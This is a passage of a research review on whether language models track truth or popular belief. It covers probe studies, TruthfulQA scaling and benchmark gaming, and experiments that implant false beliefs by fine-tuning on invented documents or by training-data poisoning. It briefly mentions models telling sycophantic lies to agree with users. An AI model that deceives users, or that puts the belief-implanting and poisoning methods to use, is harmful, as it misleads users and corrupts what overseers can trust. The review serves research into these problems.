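The high scores that probes reached on TruthfulQA, mentioned earlier, suggest that activations distinguish truth from myth. However, a probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers could score well by using their wording, because the true answer is often a denial. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such cues with new sets of myths in which some false answers contain a negation but still assert the myth. "There is no doubt that ostriches bury their heads" would be one such answer.

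Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, did not train on misconceptions. Each layer of a model adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each scaled by its own activation. Using 30 ordinary science questions, they picked the vectors whose activation was most reliably highest, or most reliably lowest, for the right answer. They then had these vectors vote on the answers in TruthfulQA. This was more accurate than earlier methods that also use no trained classifier. The right answers to school science questions are unlikely to favour denials, so wording is a less likely explanation here, and the result is some evidence that a signal chosen on ordinary facts also works on myths.

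The signal was only relative, though. On questions about everyday physical tasks, even the best vector's activations for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily when the researchers pooled all the questions. They could tell which answer was right only by comparing answers to the same question. So a model's activations may indicate that one answer is better than another without indicating that either is true.

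Outdated science offers another test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares false claims that historical figures would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that the same people would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction separating the two kinds of claim was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (their cosine was −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). The truth probe was therefore not simply detecting that somebody once believed the claim.

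But this test only separates truth from *past* belief. Most texts in a modern corpus that discuss the aether treat it as a discarded theory, so truth and the current majority still agree. The cosine is also weak evidence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary cosines explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. A cosine that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most explained 98%.

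Ying and colleagues tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. A general representation of truth about the world could explain this result, but a representation of what is accepted in the relevant texts would explain it at least as well. The probes also worked on fiction, where a statement such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only because the texts say so.

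They also tested whether probes follow truth or the user's expectations. They told the model to play a dishonest person, so the user would expect false statements, and labelled true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked objective truth would score near 0 and one that tracked expectations would score near 1. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55, which fits neither. These probes did no better at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

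A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain a spectrum of directions, some general and some specific to one kind of truth, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them. Finding the general direction required labelled examples of every kind of truth, so it may not work for a kind left out of the training.

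### Correct answers and endorsed answers

On easy questions, a model's right answers match common belief, and the model usually also judges them to be right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from the model's own judgement, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The model gave eight answers to each question about maths or film actors. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer, asked the model whether each was correct, and discarded the pair unless both judgements were confident. In one example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gave a probability of 0.86 that this was correct.

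There are four groups: right answers that the model endorses (A), right answers that it rejects (B), wrong answers that it endorses (C) and wrong answers that it rejects (D). From the average activations of these groups, Lu calculated one direction for correctness and one for the model's own judgement:

correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2.

Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction a difference-of-averages probe would find if it were computed only from cases in which the model judges its answers correctly. Such a probe therefore mixes correctness with the model's judgement, and only groups B and C can show which dominates. A probe that tracks correctness should rank B above C, while one that tracks the model's judgement should rank C above B.

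Lu tested the directions on groups B and C in subjects that had played no part in finding them.

| Test, with AUROC for the matching label | Judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Maths to films, and films to maths | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| Maths or films to general exam questions and TruthfulQA | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.49 |

Every time, the judgement direction worked in the new subject while the supposed correctness direction scored below chance, tending to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. Even an ordinary probe, trained only on labels of right and wrong, followed the model's judgement in all eight tests of transfer between maths and films.

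This matters for myths because models often state them confidently. Going by Lu's results, if a model judges a popular myth to be correct, a probe trained on another subject will probably score the myth as true. But the experiment covers only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, or rule out a correctness signal that is specific to one subject or that a linear probe cannot find.

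Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest one way wrong answers come to look right. Many texts mention Barack Obama and Chicago together. This association helps a model answer where he taught law, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the prediction changed by more than the average for correct answers.

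In Llama 3 8B, detection methods distinguished association-driven errors from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Association-driven errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of answers about the least popular. This is the closest of these results to a popularity effect, although the texts share a pair of names rather than a false claim.

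None of these studies counted how many training texts assert each claim. A direct test would use a model with a public training corpus. Researchers would train a probe on uncontroversial facts, then apply it to affirmed and negated versions of claims that the corpus mostly gets wrong. They would have to test the model before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could change how it represents famous myths.

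Contested claims, such as which river is the longest, would be harder still, because someone would first have to choose a standard of truth.

### What it means when a probe and an answer disagree

Some researchers accept that probes may not measure truth but argue that they still measure something useful. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes that probes read a model's "internal belief", its own judgement of what is true, and shows that this predicts when the model will take back a wrong answer. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar link when they challenged models that had adopted a historical character's outdated claims. The models stood by about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores. These results answer the objection that probes detect only accidents of wording. But a model's belief can be false, so the results don't show that probes measure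 truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when researchers fine-tune a model on documents that assert a false claim, probes may start to score that claim as true.

Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney while a probe gives "Canberra" the higher score. This mismatch could have a more ordinary explanation than the model knowing the answer and hiding it.

The probe learned from labelled examples how to combine thousands of numbers from inside the model, but the model itself may never combine them that way. Steering the model along a direction can help show whether the model uses it, though results vary. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along directions specific to one kind of truth, it became more confident in right answers. Steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. So a direction that a probe can read easily may play no useful part in producing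 the model's answers.

A model may also give a false answer because the prompt calls for one. A model playing Aristotle, for example, will answer that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe to score statements on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters raised the score of those characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. In such cases, a gap between the probe's score and the model's answer mainly shows that the model is imitating someone.

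The probe itself may also be at fault. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain text and applied them to text in a chat format, the probes worked at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Results also depend on which tokens the probe reads. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Orgad and colleagues' finding that the truth signal is concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer and carries over poorly between datasets.

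A model may not have one fixed belief for a probe to reveal. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Because even such consistent answers can change with the prompt, a single probe score is unlikely to show what the model believes.

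A gap between a model's answers and a probe of its activations would be most informative if the corpus mostly repeated a myth, the model repeated it too, and the probe, trained only on uncontroversial facts, still rated the truth above the myth in many different wordings. The model would then have extracted more from its corpus than the most common answer, even though users would still get the myth. If the probe rated the myth higher, the truth might still be in the activations, along a direction the probe missed.

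## Do larger models move toward truth or toward popular belief?

A larger model usually predicts its corpus better than a smaller one, which could make it either more truthful or less. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Few texts contain that wrong answer, so a model that learned more from its corpus should make fewer such errors.

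When a myth is common in the training text, better prediction moves a model toward popular belief rather than truth. A small model that has learned almost nothing about a subject may ramble or guess, but one that imitated its training text perfectly would repeat the myth as often as the text does. Lin and colleagues use the term "inverse scaling" for cases where larger models perform worse, and they expected to find it on TruthfulQA.

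A larger model may also be better at working out what kind of author is writing, as in the persona hypothesis. Greater size would then make a model more truthful when the prompt resembles careful text and less truthful when it resembles careless text.

### The 2021 results

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. It applies a literal standard of truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers accept it. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, to which they added 380 similar ones without testing them on the model.

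One person with internet access answered a sample of 250 questions, and 94% of the answers were true. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, reached 58%. With an ordinary prompt and a temperature of 0, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

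The smallest model's reply counts as true because it asserts nothing false, but it is useless. Truthfulness could therefore fall with size simply because larger models say more. Lin and colleagues also scored whether each answer was informative. Dividing the share of answers that were both true and informative by the share that were informative gives the share of informative answers that were true.

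| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% | 19% |

The last column hardly changes. GPT-3 became only slightly less truthful as it grew, if truthfulness means the share of a model's assertions that are true, with evasions counted separately. In the other three families tested, that share was higher in the largest model than in the smallest. But larger models gave misleading answers more often overall. Informative false answers rose from 59% to 79% of GPT-3's replies.

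The record score of 58% has a similar explanation. The encouraging prompt raised the largest model's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but most of the added true answers were uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

Evasion does not fully explain this pattern, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test. That version compared the probability a model gave to the true reference answers with the probability it gave to the false ones. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

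### Questions chosen against one model

Dropping the questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right lowers its score and could make it look worse than smaller models even if size had no effect. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, accepts that this could explain GPT-3's decline but notes that three other model families also score lower as they get larger.

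On a truth scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's average over all 817 questions fell from 0.33 in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest. On the 380 untested questions, it fell from 0.38 to 0.28. The selection of questions therefore seems to account for only part of the decline, although the researchers had learned what GPT-3 tends to get wrong before they wrote those 380.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether odd wording caused the larger models to do worse. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. But when they paraphrased the original questions, the largest models still did worse than smaller ones, so odd wording is unlikely to be the cause.

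### Size and fine-tuning in later models

The decline soon reversed in newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Later versions of the TruthfulQA paper show that multiple-choice scores rose slowly with size among the largest models. Extrapolating the trend for OpenAI's InstructGPT gave a score of only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, against 95% for people, though the researchers expected faster progress in practice.

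These models differed from GPT-3 in more than size. Gopher's developers had filtered its corpus more heavily. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, Anthropic's larger models were again less truthful than its smaller ones, so the effect of size depended on fine-tuning.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports results for Meta's LLaMA models before and after fine-tuning. The last column again comes from dividing the reported figures.

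| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 97% | 24% | 24% |
| LLaMA 13B | 31% | 95% | 26% | 28% |
| LLaMA 30B | 36% | 92% | 28% | 31% |
| LLaMA 65B | 45% | 86% | 31% | 36% |
| 65B, fine-tuned on human-written examples | 42% | 98% | 40% | 41% |
| 65B, fine-tuned on human and GPT-written examples | 58% | 91% | 49% | 54% |
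| 65B, fine-tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations | 77% | 87% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | over 99% | 82% | 83% |

Here the larger models were more truthful even before fine-tuning. This was partly because they gave fewer informative answers, but the informative answers they did give were also more accurate. The models differed in amount of training data as well as size, because Meta trained the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on 1 trillion.

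The choice of fine-tuning data made a bigger difference than size. Depending on the data, the 65B model's share of true answers ranged from 42% to 77%, while going from 7B to 65B raised the share from 26% to 45%. Fine-tuning on human-written examples made the model slightly less truthful by the usual count, which accepts evasions as truthful, but it produced more answers that were both true and informative.

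Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) lists the same LLaMA 65B as 57% truthful, 12 points higher than the other paper's score. Within that paper, though, Vicuna, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, scored 84%, well above LLaMA 65B, a base model (one without fine-tuning) five times its size. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) collects combined scores for truth and informativeness, which rose with model size from 29% to 53% for LLaMA. GPT-3's combined score rose only from 21% to 25%, which supports the view that its larger models were mainly less evasive.

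Fine-tuning can also lower the score. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25%, mostly because of the stage in which models learn from example answers.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create the benchmark, report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that recent base models seem to improve with size, though they are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. They also found that chat models score substantially higher than base models that do about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that fine-tuning raises scores in a way that size alone does not.

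The reason base models stopped getting worse is less clear. They may have learned more facts, or become better at detecting questions that call for a careful answer. Newer training data may also contain more debunkings of famous myths, or even the benchmark itself. *Inference-Time Intervention* found no sign that TruthfulQA had leaked into LLaMA's training data, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for LLaMA's improvement, but it is harder to rule out for models trained years after the questions appeared online.

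### What a high score is worth

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA lists one right answer with several wrong ones, and the wrong answers are often paraphrases of each other. If one option is seven years of bad luck and another is bad luck until seven years have passed, neither can be the only right answer, so both can be ruled out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, calculated that someone using simple rules like this could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

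Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a new version that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer. They argue that earlier scores are probably still valid. One reason they give is that nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer lists, so the extra options cannot have helped much. That is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five. They also found that models performed very similarly on the two versions, which is more reassuring.

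The new version still contains clues to the right answers. According to *Judging by the Cover*, right answers tend to differ from wrong ones in form, especially in how many negations they contain. A simple classifier using only six features, such as negation count and answer length, picked out right answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. A small language model fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 83%, but this overstates the flaw because a model can also recognize some right answers from factual knowledge. For example, anyone who knows about ostriches can choose between "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand" and its denial without the question.

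*Judging by the Cover* cut the 790 pairs to 476 to remove the clues, and the simple classifier scored 52% on those that remained. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets (a correlation of 0.915). So the clues can inflate scores without explaining most of the differences between models.

In January 2025, the strongest model that Evans, Chua and Lin tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they judged to be close to the human level. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave four smaller models the two-option questions together with ten web pages found by Google, and the models scored 81% to 85%. These are not the strongest models of 2026. One public leaderboard had a top score of only 66.9% in May, from a model with eight billion parameters, but developers of the best models have apparently stopped submitting results there.

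Liu, Halfaker and colleagues then told the models where the web pages disagreed and asked them to answer again. This raised scores to between 83% and 89%, but some answers got worse. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When told of the conflict, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing as illegal too. TruthfulQA was meant to expose errors that models learn in training, but this error came from the web pages in the prompt.

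### People and models on psychology myths

If models simply absorbed popular belief, they should accept myths about as often as people do. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested this with 50 statements from a book on popular psychology, including the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that handwriting reveals personality. Four models had to answer "True" or "False" and then explain their answer.

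Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The two human figures, 63% and 51%, came from an earlier study of psychology students. The models generally accepted more myths when the user claimed to "truly believe" the statement and fewer when the user was sceptical.

Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write passages supporting and debunking the myths, then showed it each passage with the question. With the supporting passages, acceptance of the myths rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but stayed at 4% for Llama 4. With the debunking passages, only GPT-4o accepted any myths, at 8%.

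The comparison with people has a serious weakness. The expected answer to every statement is "False", so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Fine-tuning could make a model reject more sweeping psychological claims without making it better at telling which are true. Including an equal number of surprising but true statements would have shown whether this had happened.

Some of the statements are also contested. The list treats "Intelligence tests are biased against certain groups" and "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" as myths, but whether they are true depends on what counts as bias or harm. A model that accepts one of them may be using a different definition rather than repeating a popular error.

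Even a perfect test would not show that the models were more truthful than their training text, because many people believe a myth without writing about it. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the training data may have contained more refutations of the myths than endorsements. They could not check because the developers do not disclose that data. The study also does not isolate the effect of size, because the models came from different companies and had all been fine-tuned.

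### Swings during pretraining

Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, shows the effect of longer training while keeping size fixed. *LLM360* (2023) tested 360 checkpoints of an open model called Amber. Amber's scores on two general tests rose throughout pretraining, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular falsehoods, seemed to fall.

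In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a less steady pattern in OLMo3 and Apertus, two newer families whose training data and checkpoints are public. They tested OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion, using only checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, before the developers changed the mix of training text.

Their "Truthy Answer" test begins with examples that are obviously true or false. One prompt might label "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" as true and "The Renaissance began in Japan" as false. The model then has to judge less obvious claims:

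- 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year;
- 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

The examples fit both a rule based on truth and a rule based on how true a claim sounds, because the true claims also sound true. Only the test claims can distinguish the two rules, just as only myths can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks common belief. A model that judges claims by how they sound will reject the true claim about Mercury and accept the false one about frogs.

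Scores on this test repeatedly jumped up and down between nearby checkpoints, even after trillions of tokens. If training steadily taught models to prefer truth, the scores should have risen and stayed high. The clearest figures come from a related test in the same study, where the answers to the example sums are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the final sum breaks the sequence. OLMo3 32B solved 81% of these final sums after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

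Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- General noise: the same models' scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining.
- A sharp pass mark: a small change in probability can flip an answer from right to wrong. But the swings remained when the researchers measured the gap in probability between the right and wrong answers.
- Unstable training steps: one more step of training barely changed the answers, even with much larger updates than usual.
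- Random differences between neighbouring checkpoints: averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings on the number-sequence test but did not remove them.

They suggest that different ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which one the model uses. In a small trial with the number sequences, they continued training the model on text that had favoured either copying the pattern or doing the sums, and the model settled into the intended behaviour. This supports their account, but they did not run the trial on truth and misconceptions.

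Across the whole set of tests, larger models more often gave the answer that required understanding, while smaller ones took longer to do so or never did. On harder tasks, though, the larger models also swung back and forth. They also had no advantage when the researchers compared models that had used the same amount of computation. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so OLMo3 32B after one trillion tokens has used about as much as OLMo3 7B after 4.6 trillion. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from the extra computation used in training.

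The swings also cast doubt on older comparisons that used one checkpoint per size. A small model could beat a large one just because of which checkpoints were tested. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints of each model would reduce this risk.

The test has two limitations. The correct answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception, so a checkpoint that temporarily favours one word would do better on one list and worse on the other. The examples also leave it unclear whether the task is to judge truth or plausibility, so a poor score doesn't prove that a model has lost the facts. The same checkpoint might answer correctly if asked directly about frogs.

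### Contested claims

TruthfulQA uses questions that reliable sources could settle. The public disputes some other claims even though experts agree on them, and on others experts disagree too. For such claims, a model can be right or wrong only by a stated standard, such as the verdict of fact-checkers.

Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, used that standard in FactCheckQA, a dataset of 20,871 claims with verdicts from organisations that follow an international code for fact-checkers. The verdict was clearly true or false for 14,225 claims, and 88% of those were false. The prompt gave the date and country of the fact-check because some answers depend on them. For example, "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 but not in 2023.

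A model that rejected every claim would be right 88% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers scored each model by averaging the share of true claims it accepted and the share of false claims it rejected. They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2. The last column below shows plain accuracy, estimated from their figures.

| PaLM-2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Average of the two | Plain accuracy |
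|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% | 85% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% | 76% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% | 78% |

The smallest model would have ranked first on plain accuracy, although it rejected nearly everything. The average improves with size, but only because larger models accepted more of the true claims. L accepted no fewer false claims than S. This is evidence that larger models agreed more with fact-checkers overall, but not that they were better at rejecting false claims.

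Agreement with fact-checkers also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. Fact-checks are public articles, and a larger model may agree with them more often only because it has memorized more of them. Fact-checkers also make mistakes, so Bashlovkina and colleagues treat agreement with them as a separate property that mostly overlaps with truthfulness.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether a sceptical user could push three open models into presenting an established finding on climate change, vaccines or evolution as one of two equally good views. The models did not retreat in this way. But most texts about evolution may well agree with biologists, so a model could defend the expert consensus by following either the experts or the majority of texts. The models had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it is hard to attribute the result to pretraining.

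When sources disagree, a truthful answer should mention the disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 disputed questions, such as whether endless scrolling is good web design, and asked for short reports. They split each report into separate claims and counted those that some pages supported and others opposed. A claim that acknowledged both views would not count, because pages on both sides would support it.

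Between 50% and 56% of the claims were one-sided by this measure. Asking for balance helped little, and the most detailed instructions made one model's result slightly worse. Without such instructions, the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 51% and 53%, so size made little difference between them. The measure can be unfair because it may split "one source supports this and another opposes it" into two one-sided claims. These results also concern documents in a prompt rather than beliefs learned from a corpus.

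None of these studies compares a model's answers with opinion polls or with the majority view in the language of the question. FactCheckQA, for instance, contains only claims in English. If writers in two languages mostly took opposite sides on the history of a border dispute, a model that followed the worldwide majority would give the same answer in both languages, while one that followed the majority in each language would contradict itself. Giving the same answer would not show that a model was following experts, since it might only be repeating the majority view in the larger language. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need questions on which expert opinion, public opinion and the views in each language's texts differ. They would also need models of several sizes, trained on the same text and tested before fine-tuning.

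## How much false text does it take to change a model's answer?

A false claim can be extremely rare in a corpus and still appear in most of the texts on its subject. As Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) note in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, FineWeb, a public collection of English web pages for training language models, contains over 15 trillion tokens. Suppose someone adds 2,000 false texts about a single question, each 500 tokens long. Together they have a million tokens, or one in every 15 million. But the model's answer depends mainly on the texts that address the question. If F of those are false and T are true, the false share is

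F / (F + T).

2,000 false texts make up 1% of the texts on a question if there are 200,000 true ones, but 91% if there are only 200. Their share of the whole training set is the same in both cases.

### Local majorities in real corpora

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public training dataset for documents that share long passages with news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of all the Chinese documents, but in 3% to 24% of those that mention a given political leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that most of this text had spread to other sites by copying.

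Differences between languages can be even larger. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in English web crawls but 17.8% of those in Uyghur. These figures don't measure falsehood, since state media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, all from broadcasters rated as editorially independent.

A local share can also grow without anyone publishing more. Among English state media pages, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% in mid-2025, probably because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages, so their articles disappeared from the data.

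Censorship has a similar effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, explains that Russian law suppresses text that contradicts the official position on certain topics, so Russian web pages on those topics tend to give a single view. A count of such pages would partly measure what people are allowed to publish.

### Training on false versions of known facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the local share directly. They paired each of 52 simple facts, such as "hockey players hit a puck", with a believable false version, such as "hockey players hit a ball". They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts that stated either version. These texts covered only the 52 facts, so the false share of the new corpus was also the local share.

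| False share of the new texts | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version or expressed no clear preference. Excluding these, roughly 7% to 14% of the rest were false when a tenth of the texts were false, and 36% to 51% when half were. The share of false answers was therefore fairly close to the share of false texts in the new data, as we would expect from how pretraining works.

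A model's preference often stayed stable for a long time and then switched quickly to the false version, which these averages don't show. When every text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or roughly 80 texts per fact.

The false answers also appeared when the researchers worded the questions differently, although the training texts had already varied in style and format. The shift carried over less well from English to Russian. As training on English text continued, right answers became less common in both languages, but the English answers moved towards the false version while the Russian ones more often became unclear.

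When the researchers asked models to justify their false answers, versions from early in training gave coherent explanations, such as the claim that helium has four protons (it has two). Later versions kept the false answers but often produced repetitive fragments instead of reasons. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell sharply, so some of the later results may reflect general damage to the model. Scores on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, stayed largely stable, which means such a test can miss new errors about particular facts.

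### Invented documents and the depth of belief

Repeating a false answer is only weak evidence that a model believes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues also tested whether models would reason from a false claim and defend it. They generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented the claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims they tested ranged from believable news events to gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

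In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per false claim, models typically began to adopt the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents helped when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. When the claim was plausible, training several times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on a larger one.

These numbers don't measure how many false web pages it would take to change the next model. The false documents came at the end of training, and few of the ordinary pages mixed in with them would have discussed the claim, so probably almost all the text about it at that stage was false. During pretraining, the same documents would be mixed with true ones about the claim. *Layer of Truth* may have found a much smaller number because its models were smaller, its test was simpler or its corpus contained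 no other text.

One of the claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested the depth of such beliefs in three ways:

- Reasoning from the claim: they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models mostly gave answers that fitted the false claims, except for the most implausible ones.
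- Resistance to challenge: they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to rely on common sense, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Most beliefs survived, and the models often argued back.
- Internal representation: they applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most claims, the probes rated the false version as true and the original fact as false.

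Longer reasoning hardly helped. In one case, a model noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F.

The implanted beliefs were less secure when they contradicted basic science. The model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that separated most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Where it worked, it may have detected traces of the artificial documents rather than disbelief.

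Varied documents produced deeper beliefs than paraphrases of a single description. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, the paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions, but much less well on questions that required reasoning from the claim.

Models learned equally well from documents that cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all. All the documents about a claim agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. That may be why apparent credibility made no difference here, even though the earlier evidence suggests that models learn more from sources with a good record.

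### False claims in the prompt

A prompt can change a model's answer, but usually less deeply than training does. Slocum and colleagues also wrote prompts that presented the false claims convincingly. The models used the claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make false claims in a prompt more persistent, because researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief during a safety test. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, stating each document's claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then put claims there that had not appeared in training. They counted a model as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source.

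On simple questions, the original model met this standard in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 claims, and to 86% after training on documents about 10,000. The number of documents per claim mattered less. In a separate experiment with 40 training claims, the rate was 8% for the original model, 21% with one document per claim, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. These figures measure how well the behaviour carried over to new claims, not how many documents it takes to implant a particular claim.

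In that experiment, the original model went along with the new claims in 30% of its answers, but it mostly attributed them to the prompt, which gives the user a chance to doubt them. The fine-tuned model mentioned the prompt less often. When the marked claim was false, words such as "false" and "wrong" were also less prominent in its activations than in the original model's. Still, the fine-tuned model gave up the claims under pressure more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about each claim.

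### Medical myths and state media

Evidence on medical misinformation is less precise about quantities. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review, reports that models can reproduce myths about vaccines and alternative cancer treatments from their training data, often with scientific-sounding explanations added. It also describes work by Alber and colleagues, who showed that planting false text in training data can corrupt medical models. The risk seems greatest for topics that few pages cover. Many thousands of pages discuss vaccine safety, but a rare drug interaction may have only a handful, which a few false pages could outnumber. Showing that a model can elaborate on a myth doesn't establish how much false text it learned from, or how often it would repeat the myth when asked a neutral question.

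The studies of state media are more informative about training, although they measure how favourable an answer is to a government, not whether it is false. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After 64,000, it answered that China is not an autocracy, while the original model had answered that it is.

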